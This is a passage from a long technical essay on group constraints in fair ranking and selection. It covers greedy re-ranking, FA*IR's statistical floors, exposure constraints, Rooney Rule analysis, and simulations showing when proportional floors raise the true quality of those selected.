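A3 scored 6 and B2 scored 4.9. Nobody has shown that either assessment was wrong, yet under the floor A3 loses the place to B2 because of a general belief about two groups. A3 may never have benefited from any bias. The selector is judging an individual by group membership, which rules against discrimination are supposed to prevent. If the belief is false, the selector has also chosen a worse candidate.

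The objection treats the scores of 6 and 4.9 as if they measured merit accurately. If B's scores are 30% too low, B2 is the better candidate, and ranking by score denies B2 a place because of group membership. In that case, anyone who wants the best candidate to win should support the floor. Leaving the scores unadjusted isn't neutral either, because it assumes that a given score reflects the same merit in both groups.

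This reply works when there is good evidence of bias. The hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues had such evidence, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. A low impact ratio is not enough evidence, because people choose whether to apply for a particular job, so the applicants from two groups may not be equally talented even if the groups are equally talented in the population. Without evidence about the scores themselves, the objector can fairly say that A3's score is at least information about A3, while we are only presuming that the two groups of applicants are equally talented.

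García-Soriano and Bonchi argue that any group constraint on a ranking, even a well-founded one, inevitably causes some unfairness to individuals. In their example, four men and four women are ranked, and for every k from 3 to 8, the top k places must include at least k/2 men and k/2 women, rounded down. The permitted ranking closest to the original scores moves one man down one place and another down two, while the other two men lose no places.

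They propose drawing the ranking by lottery from four permitted ones, with probabilities that make each man lose the same average of 0.75 places. In a single draw, a man can lose more than that. The man originally second comes first in 56% of draws and fifth in the other 44%.

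## What do group constraints require, and how is the constrained ranking computed?

A group constraint can set the minimum number of candidates the selector must take from a group (a floor), the maximum number the selector may take (a ceiling), or both. If everyone in the pool belongs to one of two groups, a floor for one group also sets a ceiling for the other. For example, a selector who must give women at least two of four places can give men at most two.

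Rules often state a floor as a share of the places, which may not be a whole number. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (2025) points out that a 50% share of three places must allow either one or two people, because otherwise no ranking could satisfy it. Ando and Yokoi (2026), in *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints*, describe a convention that rounds floors down and ceilings up.

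When order matters, the limits can apply to every prefix of the ranking. Each count has to start from the top, because a 50% rule applied to each place separately would round to "zero or one woman" and allow every man to come before every woman.

### Eight applicants for four places

The earlier example of eight college applicants, from the survey by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, also shows how constraining a set differs from constraining every prefix.

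| Applicant | Sex | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b | Man | 14 |
| c | Man | 12 |
| d | Woman | 11 |
| e | Man | 10 |
| f | Woman | 8 |
| k | Woman | 7 |
| l | Man | 6 |
| o | Woman | 4 |

Half of the applicants are women, so a proportional floor reserves two of the four places for them. The last column below applies the usual logarithmic discount for lower places.

| Requirement | Ranking | Total score | Discounted score |
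| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | b, c, d, e | 47 | 31.4 |
| Two women among the four | b, c, d, f | 45 | 30.5 |
| Half women in every prefix, rounded down | b, d, c, f | 45 | 30.4 |

The floor on the set replaces e with f, but men still hold the first two places. This matters if the college interviews in order and might stop early. The rule for every prefix requires a woman in the first two places, so c and d swap. The swap leaves the total at 45 and barely lowers the discounted score.

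Rounding has a larger effect here than the prefix rule. If the women's floors were rounded up instead of down, a woman would have to come first, and the best ranking would be d, b, f, c, with a discounted score of 29.0.

### Filling the places one at a time

With one attribute and two groups, a simple procedure finds the best ranking:

1. Sort each group by score.
2. At each place, check whether a group would miss its floor for that prefix if someone else took the place. If so, take the group's best remaining member.
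3. Otherwise, take the best remaining candidate from either group.

For the eight applicants, b takes first place because no floor applies yet. The first two places must include at least one woman, so d comes second. The first three places still need only one woman, so c comes third. The first four need two, so f comes fourth. If the rule covers only the final set, the selector works backwards to find when it must choose a woman. Two women in the first four places means at least one in the first three, so the ranking is b, c, d, f.

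The procedure is greedy, meaning it fills each place without reconsidering earlier ones. It still finds the best ranking by score if earlier places count for more than later ones. Within a group, the higher scorer should always come first, because swapping two such people leaves every group count unchanged. So the only choice at each place is between the best remaining man and the best remaining woman.

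Suppose another valid ranking also keeps each group in order but differs from the greedy one. The two rankings match before the first place where they differ, so a floor that requires a woman in that place requires one in both. The difference therefore can't come from a floor, and the greedy ranking must have the higher scorer there. Swapping that person into the same place in the other ranking raises its value.

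This swap never violates a floor. If the higher scorer is a woman, the swap only moves a woman up. If the higher scorer is a man, he was the best man left, so women held every place from his new position to just above his old one. The swap lowers the number of women by one in each prefix that ends at one of those places. The ranking still satisfies the floors because they already allowed a man in the first of those places and rise by at most one per place. Repeating such swaps turns the other ranking into the greedy one, so the greedy ranking is at least as good.

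Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi prove that a greedy procedure is optimal for any number of groups with ceilings, as long as no candidate belongs to more than one group. When there are both floors and ceilings, they use a slower method that treats the ranking as a flow through a network and finds the best flow.

Ando and Yokoi instead aim to stay as close as possible to the original ranking. They measure distance by the number of pairs of candidates whose order changes, so b, d, c, f, followed by the other four in their original order, is two pairs away from the ranking by score. They show that a greedy procedure finds the closest valid ranking for separate groups and for nested ones, such as countries within continents, if the floors and ceilings grow roughly in proportion to the length of the prefix. The proof is harder than it looks because a swap that makes one prefix meet its floors and ceilings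 can make another violate them. Ando and Yokoi think an earlier proof for a similar problem needs further justification on this point.

Re-ranking of this kind can follow any scoring model. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes its use in LinkedIn's recruiter search. But the procedure relies on accurate records of who belongs to which group. Errors in these records, which Mehrotra and Vishnoi study in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, can seriously undermine the guarantees. Suppose the records in the ten-candidate example wrongly put A3 in group B. The original selection of A1, A2, B1 and A3 then already satisfies a floor of two, and B2 still gets no place. The highest-scoring members of the favoured group are the most likely to fill a floor by mistake, because their scores put them ahead of the people the floor should help.

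### Why overlapping groups are harder

A candidate who belongs to several groups can count towards several floors at once, and the greedy procedure may then miss the selection with the highest total score. Suppose there are two places, and the selection must include at least one woman and at least one Black candidate. The pool contains a white man with a score of 10, a Black man with 6, a white woman with 6 and a Black woman with 1. The greedy procedure takes the white man first, because the Black woman can still satisfy both floors. It must then take her, for a total of 11. Selecting the Black man and the white woman would give 12.

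Finding the best selection can be extremely slow in large cases. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi prove that if candidates can belong to three or more constrained groups, even checking whether a valid ranking exists is NP-hard. This means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. In the proof, they treat each candidate as a set of group memberships and each ceiling as a limit on how many of the chosen sets may include the same group. Choosing sets under such limits is a well-known hard problem.

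The difficulty is often manageable because candidates with the same combination of groups differ only in their scores. An exact method by Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi therefore tracks only how many people the ranking has taken from each combination. Two sexes and three races make six combinations, which gives 8,008 sets of counts for up to 10 places but about 1.7 billion for up to 100. They also offer a fast approximation for ceilings. When candidates belong to at most three groups, it guarantees only a fifth of the best possible value, and it may take up to twice as many people from a group as its ceiling allows. They expect it to do better on real data.

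Even the best valid selection can treat some groups badly. In another example from the survey, twelve applicants compete for four places, which must go to at least two men, two women, one white applicant, one Black applicant and one Asian applicant. The four highest scorers are all white and total 68 points. The best valid selection totals 53 and consists of the top two white men, a Black woman with 10 points and an Asian woman with 6. It leaves out the top woman (16 points), the top Black applicant (11) and the top Asian applicant (7).

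Another valid selection includes the best woman and the best Black applicant, and totals 52. The survey describes a method by Yang and colleagues that adds rules to balance such losses across groups. If the scores are biased between groups, one point of total score may well be worth giving up, because a constraint still relies on the order within each group.

### FA*IR and the allowance for chance

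A proportional floor on every prefix is so strict that a fair process can violate it by chance. Suppose a process tosses a coin for each place, giving it to the best remaining woman on heads and the best remaining man on tails. Over 12 places, 58% of such rankings would have fewer women than half the places, rounded down, in at least one prefix. FA*IR, the method by Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, therefore rejects a ranking only when the shortfall is too large to attribute to chance.

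The user chooses a target share, p, and a test level, the accepted risk of rejecting a fair ranking. For the first i places, the method uses the binomial distribution to calculate

F(m; i, p) = the chance of m or fewer women in i places, if each place independently goes to a woman with probability p

The minimum for that prefix is the smallest m for which this chance is above the test level. With a target share of 0.5 and a level of 0.1, three men in the first three places are acceptable, because a fair coin would produce that result 12.5% of the time. Four men in the first four places are not, because the chance is 6.25%. The minimum therefore rises to one woman at the fourth place, two at the seventh, three at the ninth and four at the twelfth.

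Testing every prefix rejects more fair rankings than intended, because a ranking can fail at any of several places. Of all rankings generated by coin tosses, 6.3% fail because they have no woman in the first four places. Another 3.1% first fail at the seventh place because they have too few women by then, 3.5% at the ninth and 1.7% at the twelfth. In total, 14.6% fail, compared with the intended 10%.

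FA*IR corrects this by making each test more lenient. Its algorithm goes through the places where the minimum rises and tracks the probability of every count of women, discarding the rankings that have already failed. It then searches for a significance level at which the total failure rate is 10%. For a target share of 0.5, this level is 0.0313 for 40 places, 0.0207 for 100 and 0.0096 for 1,000. A standard correction for independent tests would set it at about 0.001 for 100 places, which is far too lenient because successive prefixes contain mostly the same people.

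| Women required | Half of every prefix, rounded down | FA*IR, uncorrected | FA*IR, corrected for 100 places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 2 places | First 4 | First 6 |
| 2 | First 4 | First 7 | First 9 |
| 3 | First 6 | First 9 | First 12 |
| 4 | First 8 | First 12 | First 15 |

Once it has these minimums, FA*IR fills the places with the same greedy procedure as before. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues prove that the result keeps each group in score order and minimises two kinds of loss. One is the largest score gap between someone left out and a lower scorer who got in, and the other is the largest gap between someone on the list and a lower scorer placed above them. They chose these measures over a total so that users can see which individual bears the greatest loss.

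In their experiments, they set the target share to a multiple of 0.1 close to the group's share of the pool. One dataset contained scores from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and they ranked the people least likely to reoffend. Others contained German credit ratings and US college admission test results. The quality column shows NDCG, where 1 means the same quality as ranking by score alone.

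| Ranking and group | Share of pool | Share by score alone | Target | Share with FA*IR | Quality | Places lost by the worst-affected person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, African Americans | 51.2% | 25% | 0.5 | 46% | 0.986 | 319 of 1,000 |
| Credit, under 35 | 54.8% | 24% | 0.6 | 50% | 0.991 | 30 of 100 |
| Credit, under 25 | 14.9% | 9% | 0.2 | 15% | 0.998 | 7 of 100 |
| SAT, women | 53.1% | 49% | 0.6 | 57% | 0.9996 | 365 of 1,500 |

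Ranking quality, as measured by NDCG, hardly changes, partly because NDCG gives the most weight to the top positions, where FA*IR changes little. A few individuals can still drop many places. NDCG is also computed from the original scores, which may be biased, so some of the measured loss may be a gain in true quality.

Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues compared FA*IR with a method that gives each member of the disadvantaged group the score of the equally ranked member of the other group. FA*IR caused the same or smaller losses in the order of the list on every dataset. But part of this advantage comes from requiring less representation of the disadvantaged group. On the COMPAS data, FA*IR selected 46% African Americans, compared with 51% for the other method.

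That shortfall follows from the test. For a target of half, the corrected minimum is about 463 of 1,000 places, or 40 of 100. Allowing a shortfall makes sense for an auditor who wants to know whether a list could have come from a fair process. It is less suitable for correcting a known bias, because a selector can stay at the minimum every time, so a shortfall that could be chance in one list becomes systematic. In short lists, the test may not change the ranking. With four places, it requires only one woman, so the original ranking of b, c, d and e would pass. In the ten-candidate example, A3 would also keep B2's place.

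### Sharing out attention instead of places

An exposure constraint limits differences in the attention that groups receive. It can require that groups receive equal average exposure or exposure in proportion to their merit. In Singh and Joachims's example, six job applicants had nearly equal relevance but very unequal exposure. Singh and Joachims look for the most useful rankings that satisfy such a constraint.

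A single ranking usually can't satisfy the equal-exposure constraint exactly, because someone has to come first. The ranking b, d, c, f gives the women an average exposure of 0.53 and the men 0.75, even though every prefix meets its floor. A lottery over rankings can remove this difference. If d comes first and b second in 59% of draws, and their order is reversed in the other 41%, both groups have an expected exposure of 0.64. The expected discounted score falls from 30.4 to 29.7. No other lottery over these four people achieves equal exposure with a higher expected score.

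Members of a group can receive very different exposure even when the group averages are equal. Here, d has an expected exposure of 0.85, while f, who always comes last, has 0.43. A constraint could instead require exposure in proportion to scores, but it would then depend on the scores being right. The original order would almost satisfy that constraint, since the women average 9.5 points and the men 13, a ratio of 0.73, and their exposure ratio is 0.71.

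As the survey notes, exposure constraints let a group offset a poor position in one part of the list with a better position elsewhere, while FA*IR rejects a ranking if any prefix fails. Lotteries work best in systems that show many rankings, such as a site that answers thousands of searches. An employer who draws one shortlist gets only one of the possible orders, so a candidate who loses that draw does not benefit from the average across all of them.

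### Can a better scoring rule do the same job?

A selector could also look for a scoring rule that produces a fair list without re-ranking people. Cai gives the example of a college that weights school grades and SAT results equally and admits 500 students, of whom 150 are women and 30 are Black. The college requires at least 200 women (40%) and 50 Black students (10%). Changing the weights to 0.54 for grades and 0.46 for the SAT might meet both requirements, or the college might need weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

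Every applicant is then scored by the same formula, but the new weights also change the order within each group, which a floor does not. There may be no suitable weights within the range the college considers reasonable. Cai also proves that finding suitable weights is NP-hard when there are many protected groups, even with only two attributes, because how ties are broken can determine whether the selection meets its floors.

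*Scoring Is Not Enough* (Singh, Kash and Ohannessian, 2026) identifies a more general limit on rules that score each candidate by relevance and group, then sort by score. Even with perfect knowledge of relevance, no fixed rule of this kind can always reach the best trade-off between usefulness and equal attention, because fairness depends on who else is in the list.

For example, suppose one candidate from group A and three from group B are all equally relevant. Ranking the A candidate second gives it an exposure of 0.63 and the B candidates an average of 0.64. But a fixed rule gives all the B candidates the same score, so the A candidate must come either first, with far more exposure than the others, or last, with far less. Adding random noise to the scores would put the A candidate second only some of the time.

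Singh and colleagues tested this on artificial lists of eight items, short enough to check every possible order. A trained model with randomised scores did no better than the best fixed scoring rule, and both fell well short of the best trade-offs. Greedy re-ranking came close when usefulness had more weight than fairness. Beam search, a version that kept four partial rankings at a time, also did well when fairness had more weight. Re-ranking generally gave better trade-offs on COMPAS data too, although the methods' results converged when only usefulness counted.

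These results concern differences in attention within each list, so they don't show that every floor needs re-ranking. The re-ranking methods assume the relevance scores are correct or learn them from data. If those scores understate one group's merit, better re-ranking won't reveal the error.

### Choosing the floor share

None of these procedures can determine how large the floor should be. Sometimes an official target sets the floor, such as the US goal that people with disabilities make up 12% of the workforce in federal agencies. Otherwise, the selector has to choose a population for comparison. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 20 places. Women make up 30% of all applicants, 40% of the 400 applicants who hold a required licence, and 50% of the local population.

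| Basis | Women's share | Floor for 20 places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | 30% | 6 |
| Qualified applicants | 40% | 8 |
| Local population | 50% | 10 |

Research on fair ranking usually uses each group's share of all applicants, and both Cai and the survey define proportional representation this way. This choice assumes that both groups of applicants are equally good, which looks doubtful in this example because 53% of the women have the licence, compared with 34% of the men.

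Using the qualified pool allows for such differences only if the test of qualification is unbiased. In the ten-candidate example, suppose the selector counts anyone with an estimated utility of at least 6 as qualified. Three people from A and one from B meet that standard, so B's share is 25%. That guarantees B one of the four places, which it already has in the biased selection. By true utility, two people from B would qualify alongside the three from A, and B's share would be 40%, or 1.6 places. Rounding up to two would produce the best selection, but rounding down to one would leave the biased selection unchanged.

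The population share makes sense when the selected group is meant to represent the public, as with political candidates. It is harder to justify as a correction for biased scores. A floor of 10 women would give places to 3.3% of the women who applied and, if men took the other 10, to 1.4% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.43 for men. That floor would be the right correction only if women were half of the 20 best applicants despite being 30% of the pool. This could happen if less qualified women were much more reluctant to apply than less qualified men, but the population share alone is not evidence of it.

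## When does a constraint raise the true quality of those selected?

A floor raises the quality of a selection if the people it brings in are better, on average, than the people they replace. When two groups are equally good and there are many places, a floor equal to the disfavoured group's share of the pool recovers nearly all the quality lost to bias. With only two or three places, the same floor can lower quality even if the scores are badly biased.

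### One reserved place on a shortlist of two

Kleinberg and Raghavan studied the Rooney Rule for a committee that picks two finalists from a large pool. There are r minority candidates for every majority candidate, and both groups' potential follows the same power law, a distribution in which a few people are far ahead of everyone else. The share of people whose potential exceeds t is

t^−(1 + δ), for any t of at least 1

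A smaller tail parameter, δ, makes very high potentials more common. With δ = 1, one person in 100 has a potential above 10, and one in 10,000 has a potential above 100. Kleinberg and Raghavan chose power laws because they fit lifetime citations, sales and downloads fairly well.

The rule has no effect if the committee would have picked a minority finalist anyway. Otherwise, the best minority candidate replaces the second-best majority candidate.

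The simplest case is extreme bias, where the committee ranks every majority candidate above every minority candidate. Let z be the expected potential of the best majority candidate. In a large pool, the two people competing for the second place have these expected potentials:

second-best majority candidate: z × δ/(1 + δ)

best minority candidate: z × r^(1/(1 + δ))

The rule therefore raises the expected total when

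r > (δ/(1 + δ))^(1 + δ)

With δ = 1, the second-best majority candidate is worth half as much as the best. The best member of a group a quarter the size of the majority is also worth half as much as the best majority candidate, so the threshold is r = 0.25. The threshold falls towards zero as the tail gets heavier, and stays below 0.37 however light the tail is.

Reserving one of two places for the minority can raise the true quality of those selected even when the minority is only 30% as numerous as the majority. If we split the majority into two halves, each half is still larger than the minority, so the best person in each has a higher expected potential than the best minority candidate. But the rule keeps the better of these two people and replaces only the weaker one, who is often far behind the other.

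The rule can raise the average even if it doesn't help in most cases. With r = 0.3 and extreme bias, the minority finalist is better than the person they replace only 41% of the time, but the average still rises if δ = 1 because the gains are larger than the losses.

### When the rule lowers quality

Milder bias makes the rule less useful. A mildly biased committee still picks outstanding minority candidates, so the rule changes the shortlist only when the best minority candidate does not look good enough to be picked without it. With a bias factor of 0.7, that candidate can be at most 1.43 times as good as the person they replace, but can be many times worse.

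Kleinberg and Raghavan derived the exact condition for large pools, which is accurate to about 1% with as few as 50 majority candidates. For δ = 1, it simplifies to

2√r × [(1 + c)^1.5 − (c + 1.5) × √c] > 1, where c = r × β²

| Minority candidates per 100 majority candidates | The rule helps if the bias factor is below |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.54 |
| 75 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.11 |
| 25 or fewer | Never |

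These thresholds are hard to meet. The research on managerial jobs implied a factor of about 0.5, which would be severe enough only if the minority were at least 83% as numerous as the majority. The reviewers' markdown in the Swedish fellowship scores, a factor of about 0.91, would be far too mild.

The rule can also improve the shortlist more often than it worsens it and still lower its average quality. With equal groups, δ = 1 and a bias factor of 0.6, the minority finalist is better than the person they replace in 54% of the cases where the rule changes the shortlist. But these finalists are worth about 6% less on average than the people they replace, because β limits how much better they can be but not how much worse.

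Reserving one place is more likely to raise true quality on a longer shortlist, because the majority candidate it displaces is weaker. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the rule helps with a given number of finalists, it also helps with one more. With equal groups, δ = 1 and a bias factor of 0.7, the candidate the rule adds has 15% lower true quality than the one displaced on a shortlist of two, 1% lower on a shortlist of three, and 7% higher on a shortlist of four.

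The effect of the tail is harder to predict. If r = 0.3 and the bias factor is 0.1, the rule helps when δ = 1 but not when δ = 0.5. People's potentials differ more with the heavier tail (δ = 0.5), so a tenfold markdown changes the ranking less. The committee is then more likely to find the best minority candidates without the rule.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also considered distributions with a maximum. With equally sized groups and two finalists, the rule helps once the pool is large enough, provided bias keeps minority candidates' scores below some level short of the maximum. The benefit may be tiny. If each group has 100 candidates whose potential is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best minority candidate averages 0.990 and the second-best majority candidate 0.980.

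To apply these results, an employer needs an estimate of the bias. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to get one from past decisions if the employer made one hire at a time. When N of m hires came from the minority, the most likely bias factor is

β = [N / ((m − N) × r)]^(1/(1 + δ))

Suppose the groups are the same size and the minority received 20 of the last 100 jobs. The estimate of bias is 0.5 if δ = 1 and 0.71 if δ = 3, so the employer also needs to know δ, which describes the shape of the tail. The method treats the whole shortfall as bias, so the estimate is wrong if the groups differ in potential.

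### Proportional floors in larger selections

The main problem with reserving one of two places is that the two best candidates often come from the same group by chance. If two large groups are equally numerous and equally good, this happens half the time, and choosing one candidate from each group then leaves out one of the best two. In larger selections, each group's share of the best candidates varies much less. If each group has 500 candidates, the number from group B among the best 100 averages 50, with a standard deviation of about 5.

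Celis and colleagues use this regularity to design a floor that doesn't depend on the bias factor: the group's share of the pool, applied to every prefix of the ranking. They prove that if true utilities in both groups are spread evenly over the same range, the expected loss compared with ranking by exact scores becomes negligible as the number of places grows. This holds for a plain selection and for a ranking with the usual logarithmic discount.

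Suppose each group has 500 candidates with true utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there are 100 places. The bias factor is 0.7, so nobody in B can score above 0.7, while about 150 people in A do. The selector therefore fills every place with the best fifth of A, whose average utility is 0.9, for a total of 90. If at least 50 places must go to B, the selector takes the best tenth of each group instead, which raises the average to 0.95 and the total to 95. Selecting on exact scores would raise the total by only about another 0.05.

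The table shows other floors, ignoring small chance variations.

| Places guaranteed to B | True total, bias factor 0.7 | True total, exact scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| 10 | 91.8 | 95.0 |
| 25 | 93.8 | 95.0 |
| 50 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| 75 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

With this much bias, any floor from 1 to 99 is better than none, and a floor of 25 recovers three quarters of the loss. If the scores turn out to be exact, a floor of 50 lowers the true quality of those selected by only about 0.02 on average, because sometimes slightly fewer than 50 of the best candidates are in B. So if the groups really are equally good, a proportional floor protects against bias and does little harm when there is none.

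The benefit is smaller when the bias is milder. At a factor of 0.9 and without a floor, the selector takes about 26 people from B and gets a total of 93.9, so a floor of 50 adds only about 1.1.

A similar result holds for heavy tails if there are enough places. Under a power law with δ = 1 and the same bias factor of 0.7, a floor of 50 raises the total by about 1.5%, although reserving one of two places lowered it. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi, 2022) proves that near-proportional floors recover almost all the lost utility in large selections for any continuous distribution of non-negative utilities.

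### Exam scores and citation counts

Celis and colleagues also tested floors on data from India's engineering entrance exam. They treated the 2009 scores as true utility and simulated a biased manager choosing 100 people from 1,000. Women made up half, a third or a quarter of the pool, and the bias factor was 1, 0.5 or 0.25. They averaged the results over 5,000 simulated pools for each setting.

When the manager was biased, floors up to the women's share of the pool raised the ranking's true utility, and the best floor brought it close to the utility achieved with exact scores. When the manager was unbiased, floors lowered it only slightly unless they were very high. Results were similar in a simulation based on scientists' citation counts, which have a much heavier tail. But the biased managers in these simulations marked women down by at least half, which is more than most of the measured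 biases described earlier, so the gains would probably be smaller in practice.

In a second simulation, Celis and colleagues assumed that the exam itself was biased. They filled 10,000 places and used the correction described earlier, which gives women the same mean as men. Selecting by score alone gave women about 10% of the places. Setting a floor for women's share anywhere between 11% and 19.4% raised the average true utility of those admitted, and a 15% floor raised it most.

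A floor proportional to women's share of candidates, about 25%, would have lowered the average among those selected, probably because the correction equalised men's and women's mean scores but not their spreads. After the correction, women's scores have a standard deviation of about 42, compared with 52 for men, so women still make up less than a quarter of the very highest scorers. Equal means are therefore not enough to justify a proportional floor in a selection this competitive.

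The simulation also covered extra seats for women, a policy the institutes introduced in 2018. Adding seats lowered the average utility of those admitted at every target above 10%. This comparison is less informative about floors, because the policy admits more people in total and was not meant to maximise that average.

### When one group's scores are less accurate

Constraints can also help when the scores contain no bias but are noisier for one group. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) compares a selector who ranks everyone by raw score with one who adjusts each score for its accuracy, then requires both to select the same proportion of candidates from each group.

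In the earlier example of unequal accuracy, two equally good groups take a test with a reliability of 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, and the selector takes the top 1%. The average true utility of the people selected, in standard deviations above the mean, is:

| Selection method | A's selection rate | B's selection rate | Average true utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw scores | 0.35% | 1.65% | 1.92 |
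| Equal selection rates | 1% | 1% | 2.13 |
| Scores adjusted for accuracy | 1.65% | 0.35% | 2.21 |

The selector who uses raw scores takes too many people from B, many of whom were lucky on the test. Equal selection rates replace some of them with better candidates from A. The selector who adjusts the scores already makes the best use of the available information, so equal rates can only lower expected quality, in this case by about 3%.

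Emelianov and colleagues prove that if true utility has the same normal distribution in both groups, equal rates always help a selector who uses raw scores and always harm one who adjusts them. The exception is when exactly half the pool gets places, because all three methods then select the same people. A weaker requirement, such as the four-fifths rule, gives at most part of the gain or loss. The paper also derives a limit on the loss. In the example, the average under adjusted scores is at most 12% higher than under equal rates.

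The constraint that helps the first selector takes places away from the group with less accurate scores. A floor for B alone would do nothing, because B already has more than 80% of the places. Anyone considering a floor therefore needs to know how the selector uses the scores. Emelianov and colleagues say this should be fairly easy to find out, since only the selector who adjusts for accuracy needs to know each candidate's group.

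Bias and noise can also cancel each other out, so correcting only one of them can do more harm than correcting neither. In one of the paper's examples, the group with noisier scores also gets lower scores on average. When the selector takes about 40% of the pool, ranking by raw scores happens to give nearly the right number from each group, and forcing equal selection rates makes the selection worse.

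Many employers use scores only to choose whom to interview. Emelianov and colleagues had earlier modelled this with interviews that reveal each candidate's true utility. In one simulation, the employer hired 10% of the pool. Shortlisting groups at equal rates improved the quality of those hired when the shortlist contained less than about 20% of the pool or more than half of it. For shortlists between those sizes, it lowered quality by no more than 2%. The gains from short shortlists reached 40% when accuracy was very unequal between groups. Equal shortlisting rates could also lead to less equal hiring rates, because the interviews introduce a second selection.

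### People who face two biases

A selector can meet a floor for women and a floor for Black candidates in many ways, some of which leave out many strong candidates. Suppose 400 people compete for 200 places, with 100 each of white men, Black men, white women and Black women. True utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in each group. The selector is extremely biased against women and against Black people, and the two biases multiply for Black women.

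| Floors | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | True total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 125 |
| 100 women and 100 Black candidates | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 67 women and 67 Black candidates | 100 | 33 | 33 | 34 | 133 |
| 50 from each of the four groups | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |

Proportional floors for women and for Black candidates reduce the total from 125 to 100. The selector wants as many white men as possible and can take all of them only by filling every other place with a Black woman, who counts towards both floors. The selection then includes even the weakest white men and Black women, but no Black men or white women, however good.

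With floors of 67, the selection reaches 133, or 8/9 of the best possible total. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that no pair of floors for the two overlapping groups can do better than about 8/9 here. More generally, when both groups face bias and utilities are uniform, such floors always leave a gap that persists as the pool grows. Separate floors for each combination of race and sex close the gap almost completely.

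The gap may be too small to matter when the bias is moderate. If each bias factor is 0.7, so that Black women's scores are 51% too low, the selector gets a total of 146.8 without floors. Floors of 100 women and 100 Black candidates raise this to 149.95, almost the maximum of 150. Separate floors for all four combinations therefore help much more when the selector disregards a group almost entirely than when the selector marks it down by 30%.

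They are also hard to use in small selections. Five yes-or-no attributes produce 32 combinations, so a selector with 20 places can't give one to each. The theorem by Mehrotra and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming a large enough pool and a selection that takes more than a fixed share of it.

### Several institutions sharing one score

Some countries use one exam to fill places at many institutions. In India, a central body assigns more than 50,000 students a year to engineering colleges, based on their scores and the colleges they prefer. *Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases* (Celis, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) studies how bias affects such systems. In its model, the central body goes through candidates from highest score to lowest and gives each person their favourite college that still has room.

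A floor on the total number admitted from a group may not get its members into the colleges they want. Suppose the 1,000 candidates from the uniform example compete for 50 places at each of two colleges, and everyone prefers the first. With a bias factor of 0.7 and an overall floor of 50 for B, the system admits the best 50 people from each group. But all 50 people from A have higher observed scores than anyone in B, so they fill the first college and everyone admitted from B goes to the second.

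The total utility is 95, the maximum possible, because a person's utility in this model doesn't depend on the college. But the stronger members of B are worse off, and so is the first college, whose students average 0.95 instead of 0.975. A floor of 25 at each college fixes both problems.

Celis, Kumar and colleagues prove that proportional floors at every institution bring total utility, the two groups' admission rates, and their chances of getting their first choice close to ideal values. The result requires the groups to have the same distributions of utility and of preferences. In a simulation using the 2009 engineering exam scores, floors at each institution gave the disadvantaged group at least 90% of the other group's chance of getting a first choice, compared with at most 50% under overall floors.

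### If the groups are not equally good

The case for proportional floors depends mainly on the assumption that both groups have the same distribution of true utility. We can drop that assumption in the earlier example of 1,000 candidates and 100 places by making B's true utilities lower than A's by the same percentage from top to bottom.

| Situation | No floor | Floor of 25 | Floor of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
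| Equal groups, bias factor 0.7 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 95.0 |
| B truly 10% lower, bias factor 0.7 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 90.3 |
| B truly 10% lower, exact scores | 91.3 | 91.3 | 90.3 |
| B truly 20% lower, with or without that bias | 90.0 | 88.9 | 85.5 |

A real difference of 10% removes nearly all the benefit of the proportional floor, even though B's scores are 30% too low, and a slightly larger difference makes the floor worse than having none. Selection from the top of a distribution is so sensitive to real differences that evidence of bias alone can't justify a floor equal to the group's share of the pool.

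A floor of 25 is a reasonable compromise for a selector who doesn't know which of the first three rows applies. It recovers much of the loss in the first, is close to the best possible floor in the second, and loses nothing in the third. But it lowers the true quality of those selected in the last row, where almost none of the best candidates are in B.

Emelianov and colleagues tested equal selection rates on the engineering exam data, treating the exam scores as true quality. Men have more of the highest scores in these data. When they added similar amounts of random error to men's and women's scores, equal rates lowered the quality of a small selection by about 2%. When they added much more error to the women's scores, equal rates raised the quality by up to 30%, because correcting for the error mattered more than the difference in true scores between the groups.

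### If the scores misorder people within a group

The theorems for floors also assume that a selector can identify the best members of the disfavoured group. The exact form of the bias matters less. Mehrotra and colleagues' results hold for any bias that preserves the ranking of people within each combination of groups, whether it lowers scores by a percentage, by a fixed amount, or by more for high scorers than for low scorers.

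The floor can raise total utility even if the ranking within B is partly wrong. In the uniform example, the floor of 50 displaces the 51st to 100th best people in A, whose average utility is 0.85. The 50 people from B who replace them average 0.95 if B is ranked correctly and 0.5 if it is ranked at random. The floor therefore raises the total as long as fewer than about 22% of B's places go to people picked at random and the rest go to its best members. If B's ranking is entirely random, the total falls from 90 to 72.5.

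This is a reason to check how well scores predict performance within each group before setting a floor.

### If the bias runs the other way

A floor for B helps only if B is the underrated group. Suppose the selector in the uniform example underrates A by 30% instead. All 100 places then go to B with or without a floor for B, so the floor leaves the total at 90 and does nothing to correct the bias against A.

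Proportional floors for both groups would raise the total to 95 whichever group the selector underrates. They suit an employer who suspects a bias but doesn't know its direction, provided the groups are equally good. Anyone who ranks applicants with a language model could face this problem, since the audits described earlier found biases in favour of women in some settings and men in others. If a model underrates women in engineering jobs and men in nursing jobs, a floor for women across all jobs would correct only the first error.

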